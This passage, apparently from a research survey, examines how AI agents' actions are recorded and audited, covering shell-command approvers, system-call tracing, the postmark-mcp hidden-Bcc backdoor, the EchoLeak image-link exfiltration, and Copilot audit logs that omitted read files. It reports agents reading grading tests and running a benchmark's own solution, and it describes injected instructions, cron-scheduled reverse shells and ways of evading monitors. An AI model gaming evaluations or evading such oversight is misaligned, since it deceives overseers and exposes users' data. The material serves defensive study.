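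The arguments of many tool calls describe the call's effect. A call to edit a file contains the path and the new text, and a call to send an email contains the recipient and the body. But a shell command often just names a program. The command's effect depends on the program's code, the files in the workspace (the folder the agent works in) and the state of the machine, none of which appear in the command.

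This matters for harmless commands too. In one run of the bibliography task, the agent wrote a few lines of Python to look up seven titles in Crossref, a register of scholarly publications. The trace shows one action, but AgentSpy recorded 35 connections to Crossref, so nobody could use the trace to check a limit on requests to outside services.

People who build harnesses know about this gap. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness with separate tools for reading, writing and editing files, plus a bash tool for everything else. When the agent changes a file with the file tools, the harness adds its path to a list of changed files. The bash tool's description warns the model that it "does NOT track which files the shell touched" and suggests running git status afterwards. That command lists changes inside the project's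 repository, but it can't show which files a script only read, what the script changed elsewhere on the machine or which hosts it contacted. The coding agent Claude Code has a similar limit in its undo feature. According to Anthropic's documentation, its checkpoints cover edits made with the file-editing tools but not files modified by bash commands.

Developers may rely more on the shell to save money. Fan and colleagues also tried a version in which bash was the only tool for accessing the workspace. Models that were good with the shell did well and cost much less to run. The largest one they tested, Nemotron-3 550B, solved 69.4% of a set of real software issues with bash alone, compared with 65.8% with the full set of tools. In that version, the harness's list of changed files would stay empty no matter how much the agent changed.

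The recorded command may not be the one that ran. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) replayed recorded calls through the layers between the harness and the program that runs. Of the 11,982 calls it classed as exposed to this problem, 1,199 (10.0%) ran as a different action from the recorded one. The rate was 67% for commands with a pair of backslashes and 100% for commands of at least 8,000 characters. In the Qwen Code harness, 30 of 31 multi-line commands ran as an empty program. This breaks the condition of faithful observation even without an attacker, because the record describes a command that the machine never received in that form.

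### Running the command before approving it

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) begins with a user who asks an agent to remove build artifacts and recompile. The agent proposes "make clean && make". The program make reads its instructions from a workspace file called the Makefile, where "clean" is a label for whatever commands are listed under it. In workspace A those commands delete the source code and the project's history, while in workspace B they delete a build folder that the next compilation recreates. Anyone who sees only the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

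Someone still has to decide whether such a command may run. Asking the user each time works poorly. Wu and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Developers therefore hand the decision to fixed rules or a second model, which usually decide by reading text. Wu and colleagues built an alternative, Caper, which runs the command first and decides afterwards.

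1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment with its own file system, in which the agent works. The container has no network access.
2. It runs the command there under strace, a Linux tool that logs the system calls of a program and of every program it starts. The agent doesn't get the output yet.
3. It condenses the log into an effects report, which lists lasting file changes, connection attempts, output and reads of credentials. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines.
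4. A language model reads the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report, and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows it, the container keeps its new state and the agent gets the output, so the command has run exactly once. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

To test this, Wu and colleagues needed commands with identical text but different effects. They took 13 small projects from YoloFS, an earlier test set. Each project has an ordinary request, such as "deploy the project to the staging directory", and a tool that carries it out. In the dangerous version, the tool also deletes or overwrites a protected file that the request doesn't mention. The harmful code is in a script, behind a Makefile, at the end of a chain of scripts, or in a compiled program whose source is gone.

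This gave 102 dangerous tasks. Each has a safe twin with the same request, command and files, except that the tool's code does only what the user asked. Blocking a twin is therefore always a mistake.

The evaluation compared Caper with five approvers that judge from text. CARE applies fixed rules and passes unclear cases to a model. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models trained to spot unsafe content or actions. Auto Mode is Claude Code's own permission system. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash throughout.

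| Approver | Harmful command blocked | Safe twin blocked | Dangerous tasks ending in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 71.6% |
| CARE | 2.0% | 2.0% | 69.6% |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 14.7% | 15.7% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.6% |
| Claude Code Auto Mode | 3.9% | 3.9% | 62.7% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 62.7% | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Caper | 84.3% | 1.0% | 7.8% |

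The five text approvers receive the same input for both members of a pair, so their figures in the first two columns are almost equal, as expected. Caper's figures differ between the two columns. The blocked and harmed shares don't add up to 100% because the agent sometimes avoids the damage by itself; even with no approver, 28.4% of the dangerous tasks ended without harm. Oddly, TS-Guard did worse than no approver. It blocked 38.9% of all commands but rarely the harmful one, so it may have stopped the agent from inspecting the tool first.

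Each system ran each task once. The 95% interval is 4.0% to 14.7% for Caper's harm rate and 0.2% to 5.3% for its twin blocks. Both intervals are wide, but the gap between Caper and the text approvers is much wider.

### Why predicting the effects was not enough

Caper's approver is a capable model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so Caper's advantage might have come from the model instead of the evidence. Wu and colleagues checked this by keeping the model and changing what it could read. In one condition, a model read the command and the files the command referred to, up to three levels deep, and predicted the effects. The approver then got the prediction in place of the observed effects.

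| What the approver read | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Whole conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Whole conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the approver was given only the command, it reacted to the command's form. It blocked every twin that ran as a bare script or compiled program, with a command such as "./run.sh", but only 11.5% of the Makefile twins and none of the script chains, where the command was the routine-looking "make go". Including the conversation helped somewhat, partly because the agent sometimes prints a script before running it, so the code appears in the text. But most of the gain in safety came from blocking more.

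Predictions reduced harm as much as observation did, but they did not reduce false blocks. Wu and colleagues attribute the false blocks to the approver's remaining uncertainty. The approver blocked every compiled twin because the predicting model could not read compiled programs. It also blocked about half of the twins whose code the model could read (46.2% of the scripts, 57.7% of the Makefiles and 46.2% of the chains).

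Clearing a safe command requires evidence that it did nothing else, which is harder to supply than evidence of one bad act. A prediction is only another model's opinion about whether the command did anything else. If a comparison of the workspace before and after the run covers every file, any file not on the list of changes did not change. The closed-world assumption is therefore reasonable for the file-change relation, though it is risky for an ordinary trace. With observed effects, the approver blocked only one of 102 twins, a compiled program.

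The observed facts also need to include the right details. When Wu and colleagues removed the changed lines from the report, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. The number of overwriting tasks that ended in harm rose from 3 to 10, while the number for deletion tasks barely changed, from 5 to 4. Without the changed lines, an overwritten file appears only as a file whose size has changed, while a deleted file is still easy to spot in a list of changes.

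When a less capable approver was given the observed effects, the share of twins blocked fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The input contained the evidence needed to tell the pairs apart, so these errors came from the approver, not the record.

Who sees the evidence, and when, also matters. The original YoloFS system shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and lets it undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Showing the same information to a separate approver before the change became permanent prevented far more harm.

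### A test set with less hidden harm

The paired tasks hide all their harm inside tools, so they favour an approver that can observe effects. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that placed agents in 716 realistic software projects. Harm could come from malicious instructions in a file or a tool's output, from the agent's own choice of a risky method, or from a reasonable request that a warning in the workspace showed to be dangerous. Excluding runs in which the agent failed to act or refused needlessly, the share of runs with a harmful violation across 13 models ranged from 54.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 84.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

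On the 682 SABER tasks that use only a shell, Wu and colleagues found harm in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 19.7% without an approver, and between 14.8% and 21.2% with the other systems. These rates aren't comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, because Wu and colleagues used fewer tasks, a different denominator and a corrected checker. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 79.6% in the Hu paper and 52.7% in the Wu paper. Caper's improvement was smaller than on the paired tasks. The agent also completed fewer tasks safely with Caper (48.6%) than without an approver (57.4%), because it more often declined or stopped to ask.

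SABER also has clear examples of both kinds of failed check. Its checker judges harm partly from the text of the commands, and Wu and colleagues found that it misread some of them. It counted a search for the letters "scp" in a file as running scp, a program for copying files to other machines, and it counted writing a script as running it. These errors came from bad rules, because the recorded commands contained everything needed to get the answer right. Better parsing, along with other corrections to the checker, lowered the measured harm rate without an approver from 22.9% to 19.7%.

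In another SABER task, the agent ran "python3 scripts/check-deps.py", apparently to check the project's dependencies. The script read the project's credentials file and tried to contact outside hosts. Nothing in the command or the request indicates this, and improving the parser would not reveal it.

### Recording system calls throughout a run

Caper traces one command at a time, while AgentSpy and AgentSight record the whole run. Both of these recorders rely on the links between processes, which are running programs. A process that starts another becomes its parent. In the bibliography example, the agent's harness starts a shell, the shell starts sync_cache.sh, and the script starts curl. Starting from the agent's process, a recorder can follow each new child and collect the system calls of the whole process tree, including those of programs that don't appear in the trace. This doesn't require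 modifying the agent or relying on its cooperation.

AgentSpy runs the agent in a small virtual machine. For its general reports, it uses Linux's audit subsystem, limited to the agent's user account and process tree, and Zeek, which logs network traffic and supplies host names. For security checks, it uses Falco, which tests each system call separately against a set of rules. The rules cover four kinds of action: reading credentials, changing or deleting files outside the workspace, running programs from untrusted places or gaining privileges, and contacting hosts that are not on the task's list. The script in the bibliography example sets off two alerts, one for the private key and one for the host.

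Bühler and colleagues tested the security rules on five attacks from Skill-Inject, a benchmark of malicious skills. The attacks were data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. They ran each one five times with the malicious instruction in the skill and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. AgentSpy raised an alert in 14 of those 18 and in none of the other 32 runs.

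All four misses were backdoors. The script changed the project's Git settings by adding a remote, an address that the agent might later send code to. The agent never sent anything there. The change stayed inside the workspace, where the rules permit writing, and involved no network traffic, so it didn't fall under any of the four headings.

Falco works on system calls that start programs and open files, so adding the remote should have left some evidence. What was missing seems to be mainly a rule to flag it. Bühler and colleagues suggest a custom rule that flags any new remote in a task that has no reason to add one. That rule also requires a list of the remotes the project is supposed to have, which no system call contains. In FORGE's terms, this is a domain fact.

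System calls also exposed conduct that involved no attacker and that a user who saw only the passing tests would not have noticed. Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models and examined the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the tests. In 16 of them they found activity unrelated to the task, including 6 in which the agent read the test files that grade its work. In 15 the agent reached its result without the guidance that came with the task, and in 2 of those 15 it ran the benchmark's own solution instead of working out the answer.

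AgentSight, by Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, adds the conversation with the model to the system calls. It uses eBPF, a technology for running small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel (the core of the operating system) whenever chosen events occur. One set of probes follows the process tree and records which programs start, which files they open and which hosts they contact. Another attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt web traffic, so AgentSight can read the agent's exchange with the model in plain text. It then links each system call to a model response using three clues:

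- the process belongs to the agent's tree;
- the call comes shortly after the response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds;
- a file name, web address or command from the response turns up among the call's arguments.

In one demonstration, an agent had to build a C program whose README directed it to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent read /etc/passwd, which lists a machine's user accounts, and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and a second language model read them and concluded that the actions did not fit the agent's stated goal. In other demonstrations, AgentSight found an agent that kept repeating a failing search and a team of six agents that delayed each other by locking files. Zheng and colleagues report these as case studies and do not count missed attacks or false alarms, so the results show that the method can work but not how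 often.

Neither system slowed the agent much. AgentSight added 0.4% to 4.9% to the running time of three tasks, and 2.9% on average, over three runs of each task with it and three without. For each of twelve combinations of model and task, Bühler and colleagues compared ten runs with AgentSpy's tools to ten without, and found no significant difference. The monitored runs were faster in eight of the twelve, which can only be chance. The agent's running time varies so much that ten runs would reveal only a large slowdown.

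### Linking a system call to the agent's action

A list of system calls has to be tied to the trace before a rule can use both. Suppose that c1 is the tool call that ran sync_cache.sh, p1 the script's process and p2 the curl process. The extra facts could look like this:

```
StartedBy(p1, c1).
ChildOf(p2, p1).
OpenFile(p2, "/home/ubuntu/.ssh/id_rsa").
Connect(p2, "drop.example.net").
```

If somebody has also listed the private keys and the permitted hosts, three rules find the tool call behind the suspicious pair of events:

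```
PartOf(p, c) :- StartedBy(p, c).
PartOf(p, c) :- ChildOf(p, q), PartOf(q, c).
Suspect(c)   :- PartOf(p, c), OpenFile(p, f), PrivateKey(f),
                PartOf(p, c), Connect(p, h), not AllowedHost(h).
```

StartedBy is the only fact that joins the two records, and the operating system doesn't supply it. *ExecWeave* (2026) points out that a process number doesn't show whether the process belongs to the main agent, a sub-agent, a tool or unrelated work running at the same time. It also argues for keeping what the agent reported separate from what the machine recorded, so that an auditor can tell which one supports a given fact.

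An agent can also cause a process to run outside its own process tree. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a malicious script and adds it to the timetable of cron, the standard Linux scheduler. An hour later, cron starts the script, which opens a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the machine. Cron isn't a child of the agent, and the agent may have finished long before. AgentSight would ignore the process because it lies outside the tree, and the hour's delay far exceeds the half-second window. Under the rules above, ChildOf would trace the script back only to cron.

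AgentLoupe makes the connection through the file by giving each exchange with the model a label and attaching it to every file that the agent writes as a result. A process that later opens or runs the file takes on the label, no matter what started it. In a test of the cron attack, the labels led from the outgoing connection back to the original request, and the average slowdown was at most 8% on each of three tasks. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks processes and files in a similar way, with a slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5%, and reconstructed a chain of events that was missing from the application's own trace.

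Labels can spread too far. Agent-Warden marks a parent process when a marked child ends, even if no data passed between them, because Cui and colleagues prefer an extra link to a lost one. FORGE also includes extra dependency edges rather than risk missing real ones. Bao and colleagues limit the spread by starting a new label with each independent request and recording a cross-reference to the old one. However, they have tested two cases and have not measured how often their labels connect unrelated events or miss related ones.

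Even a perfect link doesn't establish purpose. An attack that schedules a script can produce the same system calls as an agent scheduling that script at a user's request. Bao and colleagues make this point about writing to cron's timetable, which is harmless or malicious depending on the request behind it. Agent-Warden deliberately leaves intent out, AgentSpy relies on lists of what each task may do, and AgentSight and Caper use a language model to judge it. The model can still misjudge a request, even when the full text is available to both the model and the auditor.

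### What system calls leave out

System call logs show that a program opened a file and contacted a host, but often not what it sent. AgentSpy drops most reads and writes on files and connections that are already open, because these calls are very frequent and don't name a resource. Its record of sync_cache.sh therefore shows that the script opened a private key and contacted an outside host, but an auditor has to infer the upload. The same two events can occur when a program sends code to a Git server over SSH for legitimate reasons.

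Recording the bytes would not always show what the script sent, since programs normally encrypt web traffic before handing it to the kernel. The probes of AgentSight and AgentLoupe capture the text before encryption, but only in the encryption libraries they attach to. They would capture nothing readable from a script that includes its own encryption code or scrambles the key before uploading it.

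A local recorder can also log a request to a remote service, but not what the service does with it. Caper cannot take back data that has left the container, so it switches the network off and reports only the attempt to send data. SABER simulates its network services for much the same reason. A tool that behaves differently when it gets a real reply may run in either system without showing what it would do in ordinary use.

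A related problem is that a script may act differently from one run to the next, depending on the date, on chance or on whether it detects a sandbox. For a command that Caper allows, the observed run is the real one, so the report describes what actually happened, but only in that run. An attacker could also delay the harm or divide it among several commands that each look innocent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts to Caper in this way.

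Every system has to discard some calls because there are so many. On SABER, the raw logs behind Caper's reports had a median size of 62.5 KB, compared with 0.9 KB for the reports. Most of the omitted material was routine, such as programs loading their libraries. But each filter is another projection, so two runs that differ only in the discarded calls again look the same. Caper's reports include counts of the events they leave out, so the approver at least knows that there were more.

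Some developers only compare the workspace before and after each command. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant, does this because its recorder does not capture what happens inside a command. *EPISTEME* (2026) has the agent declare the type of each command before running it, such as read-only, and then checks the declaration by comparing hashes (short fingerprints) of the workspace files from before and after. If a hash changes during a command declared read-only, the change contradicts the declaration, but the harness can detect this only after the command has run.

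Comparing files cannot reveal which ones a program read without changing. The part of sync_cache.sh that uploads the keys changes no files, so a comparison alone would miss the theft. *EPISTEME*'s sandbox would prevent the upload because it confines commands to the workspace and cuts off the network.

Every recorder that runs inside the machine also depends on the machine's kernel. Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel is sound and that the agent has not gained control of it. An agent that controlled the kernel could switch the recorder off or feed it false events.

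## An email tool that sent hidden copies

In September 2025, a developer published postmark-mcp, an email tool for AI agents, on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. From version 1.0.16 on, the tool secretly copied outgoing emails to an outside address. The trace of an agent that used it would have looked ordinary. A recording of the system calls on the agent's machine would probably have looked ordinary too, because a legitimate mail service did the copying.

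The package was a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. The harness sends the server a tool name and arguments, and the server does the work and returns text. This server sent email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. Postmark later stated that it had no part in the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident. It did have one on GitHub, and according to Koi, the security company that reported the backdoor, the publisher of postmark-mcp copied the code from there.

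### One added line

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* prints the code of version 1.0.18 and compares it with the clean version 1.0.15. The notable change is a line that puts a fixed address into the Bcc field, which lists recipients hidden from the others. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, also gives 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. In the code that Snyk prints, the line is in sendEmail, the tool for ordinary messages, but not in a separate tool that sends messages from a template. Koi's claim that the line copied every email is therefore slightly too strong, at least for that code.

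Koi sells software that scans packages for suspicious changes. Its scanner flagged version 1.0.16, and its researchers then found the line in the code. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. This did not affect installed copies, which would keep adding the hidden recipient until somebody removed them.

The fifteen clean versions that both Koi and Postmark say the developer used to build up trust came out over only about two days. Snyk dates the first version to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* also dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September.

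None of these reports gives a count of confirmed victims. Koi's "guestimate" is that about 300 organisations were affected and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the attacker. It starts from 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that perhaps 20% are in active use and that each organisation sends 10 to 50 emails a day. The real number of affected organisations could be far below 300, because one team may download a package many times and The Hacker News (2025) gives 1,643 downloads in total, which probably includes the clean versions.

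### The trace of one message

In version 1.0.18, sendEmail accepts a recipient, a subject, a text and some optional fields, such as a sender and attachments. It has no argument for hidden recipients. After sending, it returns a short confirmation with the message's identifier, the recipient and the subject. For one email, the trace could look like this:

```
Message(m1, person, "Send Ana the link to reset her password").
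ToolCall(c1, sendEmail,
    "to=ana@example.com, subject=Password reset, textBody=...").
ToolResult(r1, c1,
    "Email sent successfully! MessageID: 7f3a,
     To: ana@example.com, Subject: Password reset").
Message(m2, agent, "I have sent Ana the link").
```

Version 1.0.15 sends the email with the reset link only to Ana, while version 1.0.16 also sends it to a stranger. The four rows are the same in both runs. (Postmark assigns a new identifier to each email, but either version could have returned 7f3a.) The model's input is also the same, so reading its reasoning or internal activations would not help tell the versions apart. The tool keeps its own log of each email, but it records only the recipient and the subject.

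Suppose the company's policy is that agents may write only to its contacts. A reasonable rule would be

```
Deny(c) :- Recipient(c, a), not Contact(a).
```

with the Recipient facts taken from the call's arguments. The rule finds Ana, who is a contact, and derives no denial in either run. No rewording would help, since the stranger's address isn't in the facts.

If the tool instead had an official bcc argument and an agent filled it in after reading a planted instruction, the address would appear in the row for c1. A rule that checked only the "to" field would still miss it, but that would be the rule author's mistake and could be fixed by deriving Recipient from both fields.

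### Why system calls may not help

For the script that uploaded private keys, system-call recording exposed a connection to an outside host. The email tool needs no such connection. Postmark's *Send a single email*, the documentation for developers, explains that a program sends an email by making one encrypted web request to Postmark's server. The recipients are fields in the body of that request, and Bcc is one of them. Both versions of the tool therefore leave the same fact about the network:

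```
Connect(p1, "api.postmarkapp.com").
```

Postmark's own servers then deliver the hidden copy, just as they deliver Ana's. The agent's machine never contacts the attacker, so a list of permitted hosts would not catch the leak. Snyk advised users to block outgoing traffic to the attacker's domain. Blocking it would not have stopped these copies, but it is a sensible precaution in case the package did something else.

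Encryption hides the content of the request but not its approximate length, and the extra field adds a little under 30 bytes. An auditor who knew exactly what the honest version would have sent could perhaps notice the difference, but only with a recorder that measures each write to the connection. The attacker could also cancel the difference by dropping an optional field of about the same length.

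Another, smaller problem is that a recorder would have to use timing or content to connect p1's request with c1. An MCP server typically starts once and then handles many calls, so its process, unlike a script's, does not belong to any single tool call.

### The request before encryption

An operator who controls the machine can record the request, including the Bcc field, before the tool encrypts it, using probes on the encryption functions or a gateway that all web traffic must pass through. The service's response is less useful because the example in Postmark's documentation contains the "To" address and the identifier but no Bcc. Even a trace that kept the full response would not have included the hidden recipient.

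FORGE would have detected the call to sendEmail but not the request that the server built from it, because its wrappers for web requests are for Python and postmark-mcp was a separate JavaScript program. However, Palumbo and colleagues mention that when FORGE approves a web request, it can add the service's password or key itself. If only a checkpoint like this held the Postmark key, a tool could not send email without going through the checkpoint, which could compare the recipients with those in the agent's call before the email went out.

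In the real package, the server read the key from its own settings. A more ambitious attacker could have sent the key to another machine and used it to send email from there, so the agent's machine would have had no requests for those emails to record.

### The mail service's delivery log

Postmark keeps its own record of each message. Through Postmark's *Messages API*, a customer can look up an email by its identifier and get the To, Cc and Bcc fields, the full list of recipients and an event for each delivery. The identifier is already in the trace, in the row for r1, so the two records join exactly:

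```
SentAs(c1, "7f3a").
Delivered("7f3a", "ana@example.com").
Delivered("7f3a", "stranger@example.net").

Suspect(c) :- SentAs(c, m), Delivered(m, a), not Addressed(c, a).
```

The predicate Addressed lists the recipients in the call's arguments. The rule derives Suspect(c1) for the altered version and nothing for the unaltered one. A company that copies all its outgoing mail to an archive would have to add the archive's address as an exception.

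Postmark writes this record, so the tool cannot leave a recipient out. Postmark advised affected users to check their email logs. A customer can read the log with the key for its account, but only for as long as Postmark keeps it, which is 45 days by default and can be set to anywhere from 7 to 365 days. A customer who had chosen 7 days would have lost the record of an email from 17 September by the 24th, a day before Snyk noted that the package had disappeared from npm. The log also cannot prevent a leak, because the stranger already has the email by the time the delivery is logged.

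The lookup relies on the identifier that the tool returned. If the attacker had sent the copy as a separate email, the record for 7f3a would list only Ana. An auditor can catch a separate email by listing all messages that Postmark sent in the period and looking for any that match no tool call. This also catches emails that an attacker sends from elsewhere with a stolen key. The check works well if the agent has its own Postmark server (Postmark's term for a separate section of an account with its own key), but badly if other software, such as a web shop that emails receipts, uses the same server.

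Postmark has since made that separation easier. According to its account of the official MCP server's first year, requests from the server now carry an identifier that appears in Postmark's logs, along with the name of the program that connected to the server and an optional label. A hostile tool could copy these details, so they are more useful for sorting legitimate traffic than for proving where a message came from. The same release masks email addresses in the server's own log, leaving only the first and last characters. This protects privacy, but an auditor who needs the recipients must switch the masking off or rely on the delivery log.

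### A record of which code ran

The two runs also differ in the code of the tool. If the harness computed a hash of the server's files and stored it with each call, the traces for 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would no longer match. With a list of reviewed versions as a domain fact, the rule is short:

```
Deny(c) :- ToolCode(c, h), not Reviewed(h).
```

The operator controls this record if the server runs on the operator's machine. When a vendor hosts the server, the operator sees only the server's answers and has nothing to hash.

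The hash has to come from the files, because a program can report the wrong version number. The code that Snyk prints for version 1.0.18 reports its version to the harness as 1.0.0. The package's description file for 1.0.18, which Snyk also reproduces, gives the version as 1.0.14.

Pinning a version means installing exactly that version until someone chooses to change it. A team that had pinned 1.0.15 would never have received the added line, even without reading any code. But the libraries the package depends on must be pinned too. The package used five, and its description file allows newer releases of each. One of them builds the request to Postmark, so a malicious release of that library could have added the Bcc field without any change to postmark-mcp. The official server now depends on three libraries and pins the exact version of each.

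A changed hash shows only that the code is different, so somebody still has to read the new version to see whether it does harm. In this case that would have been easy, because a stranger's address was written out in the code. The attack would be much harder to spot if the program fetched the address from a website while it was running.

### Effects that the tool's author declares

A tool's author could also declare what the tool does, so that the harness, the agent and the auditor need not guess from its name. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a set of simulated office and shopping tools with such labels. A "pure" tool only computes from its arguments, a "read" tool looks something up, a "write" tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a "destructive" tool makes a change that nobody can undo. Sending email is destructive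 by this definition because the recipients may already have read it. Each tool also has a list of the resources it reads and writes.

The labels make some policies easy to check. A trace passes if the user confirmed every destructive call, the agent never repeated a write that would take effect twice, and the agent looked at the current state before each change. A program checks this from the recorded calls and the labels, without a language model as judge. On test tasks that resembled the training tasks, the program counted 94 times that the small model Qwen3-4B deleted something or sent an email without the user's confirmation.

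Kovalenko and Redchych then trained small models on correct runs. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 53% to 99% on tasks like those in training, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools were not in its training. The habit of asking first transferred less well. In models trained without the labels, the habit depended on the names of particular tools, and much of it was lost when the names changed.

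MCP already has labels of this kind for read-only, destructive and repeatable tools. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, these labels are advisory under the specification, and a survey of 98,291 registered tools found them too coarse to show what a call does.

In the postmark-mcp case, the tool's declarations would have been too coarse to reveal the hidden copy. The correct label for sendEmail is "destructive" in both versions. A careful agent would ask whether to send Ana the link, the user would agree, and the trace would pass. A finer declaration, such as "writes to the mailbox of the address in the 'to' field", would be true of version 1.0.15 and false of 1.0.16. But the person who added the hidden recipient also wrote the package's declarations and would have had no reason to correct this one. The program that checks the trace compares the agent's calls with the declarations but doesn't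 test whether the tool follows them.

A false label can do more harm than a missing one. Postmark notes that programs can use the labels to approve reads automatically and to ask for confirmation before changes. If a tool that changes or sends data is labeled read-only, such programs would approve its calls automatically.

An auditor can limit the damage from a false label by storing it as the author's claim about the tool. If a tool labeled read-only deletes files, Declares(t, read_only) is still true, but Effect(t, read_only) would be false, and every rule that used it would rely on a false fact. Declarations are more useful alongside an independent record, because a delivery log that shows two recipients then contradicts a specific claim.

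### When displaying a reply sends data out

The hidden copy at least began with a tool call. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could leak data without one. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions from an employee's emails and files. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, reports that the research group Aim Labs found the flaw and disclosed it to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the course of an attack:

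1. An outsider sends an employee an email with instructions meant for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something else, and Copilot retrieves this email together with internal material.
3. Following the instructions, Copilot writes a reply that refers to an image on the web. The image's address contains some of the internal material.
4. The program that displays the reply requests the image, and the request carries the material to the outsider's server.

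The employee doesn't have to click on anything. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. The research and the catalogue entry, CVE-2025-32711, appeared on 11 June. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in an attack, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the exploitation status as "none". Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which private data is sent out in the address of a link in the reply.

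Whether a trace could expose such a leak depends on what the policy forbids. If it forbids replies that contain private data in an outside web address, the text of the reply is enough to show a violation, as long as the trace keeps it, and a rule that doesn't check for such addresses is faulty. If the policy forbids private data from reaching outsiders, the trace can't show whether a violation occurred, because it is the same whether the reply is opened in a program that loads images, which leaks the data, or in one that shows plain text, which doesn't.

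The trace lacks the request for the image. A list of the hosts that the employee's computer contacted might not show it either, because in EchoLeak the computer sent the request to a permitted Microsoft service, which then fetched the outside address. As with postmark-mcp, the service in the middle held the record that would have revealed the violation.

### Attacks that FORGE did not check

FORGE's remaining failures on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, were also in the agent's final reply. Palumbo and colleagues ran 4,745 attacks against an agent that had both FORGE's policy and repeated reminders of the user's request. AgentDojo scored 43 as successful, but in 33 of them FORGE had blocked every call the attacker wanted, and the benchmark had counted the attempt. The other 10 all came from one travel task, where the planted text asks the agent to recommend the attacker's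 hotel. Under a stricter policy, 12 attacks succeeded, all on the same task.

A recommendation needs no tool call, so FORGE had no action to stop. Anyone with the final reply could still search it for the hotel's name, which is how AgentDojo scores the task. It is harder to tell whether the reply names the hotel because of the planted text or because the hotel suits the user. FORGE's dependency edges can't show which, and a rule against all replies that depend on untrusted text would block every answer based on hotel reviews. As with non-interference, a tester would have to run the task again without the planted text to find out.

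In three other successful attacks, all from runs without the reminders, the attacker wanted the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the dates the user had requested. The user had set a price limit and asked for the highest rating, but the policy checked neither condition, so FORGE allowed the booking. Both conditions were in the user's request, so a more complete rule could have checked them.

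FORGE's policy for AgentDojo has a rule that would be useful against leaks like EchoLeak. When an agent that has read untrusted text tries to open a web page, FORGE blocks the request unless the address comes from the user or another trusted source. If the user has asked the agent to browse, FORGE also allows other addresses, as long as they carry no data from the conversation. But the rule applies only to the tool for opening web pages. If the agent puts the same address into its reply as an image, the policy has no rule for checking it, even though the program that displays the reply will make much the same request.

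An operator could close this gap by treating the display of a reply as an action and applying the same rule to every address in the text. Alternatively, the display program could refuse to load external images. The reply might still contain the address, but displaying it could no longer send the data out, so the trace would not need to record image requests for this kind of leak.

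## Copilot audit records that left out files it had read

Unlike the trace of the altered email tool, which had no field for the hidden recipient, the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in the EchoLeak case, has a field for the files Copilot reads. In 2025, however, that field could stay empty when a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it.

Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, discovered on 4 July 2025 that Copilot's audit records could omit files it had read, and described the problem in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Korman found it by accident while triggering log entries to test a feature Pistachio was developing that relied on the audit log. A user could cause the omission deliberately by telling Copilot not to link to the file. This worked for any file, including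 ones the user had never opened through Copilot. An employee about to join a competitor could have gone through documents this way unnoticed. Since Korman first caused the omission by accident, other users had probably done so too without knowing.

### What Microsoft did about it

Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft at once. On 7 July, Microsoft changed the report's status to "reproducing", and by 10 July Copilot was behaving differently. On 2 August, Microsoft told Korman that the full fix would come on 17 August and that Korman could publish from the 18th. In a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers.

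Microsoft also declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. It first told Korman that these numbers are for fixes that require customers to act, and later that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". Korman concedes that the second reason fits Microsoft's policy. Microsoft seems to have published no statement of its own, so the closest thing to an official account is these replies as Korman quotes them, and they don't explain what caused the flaw.

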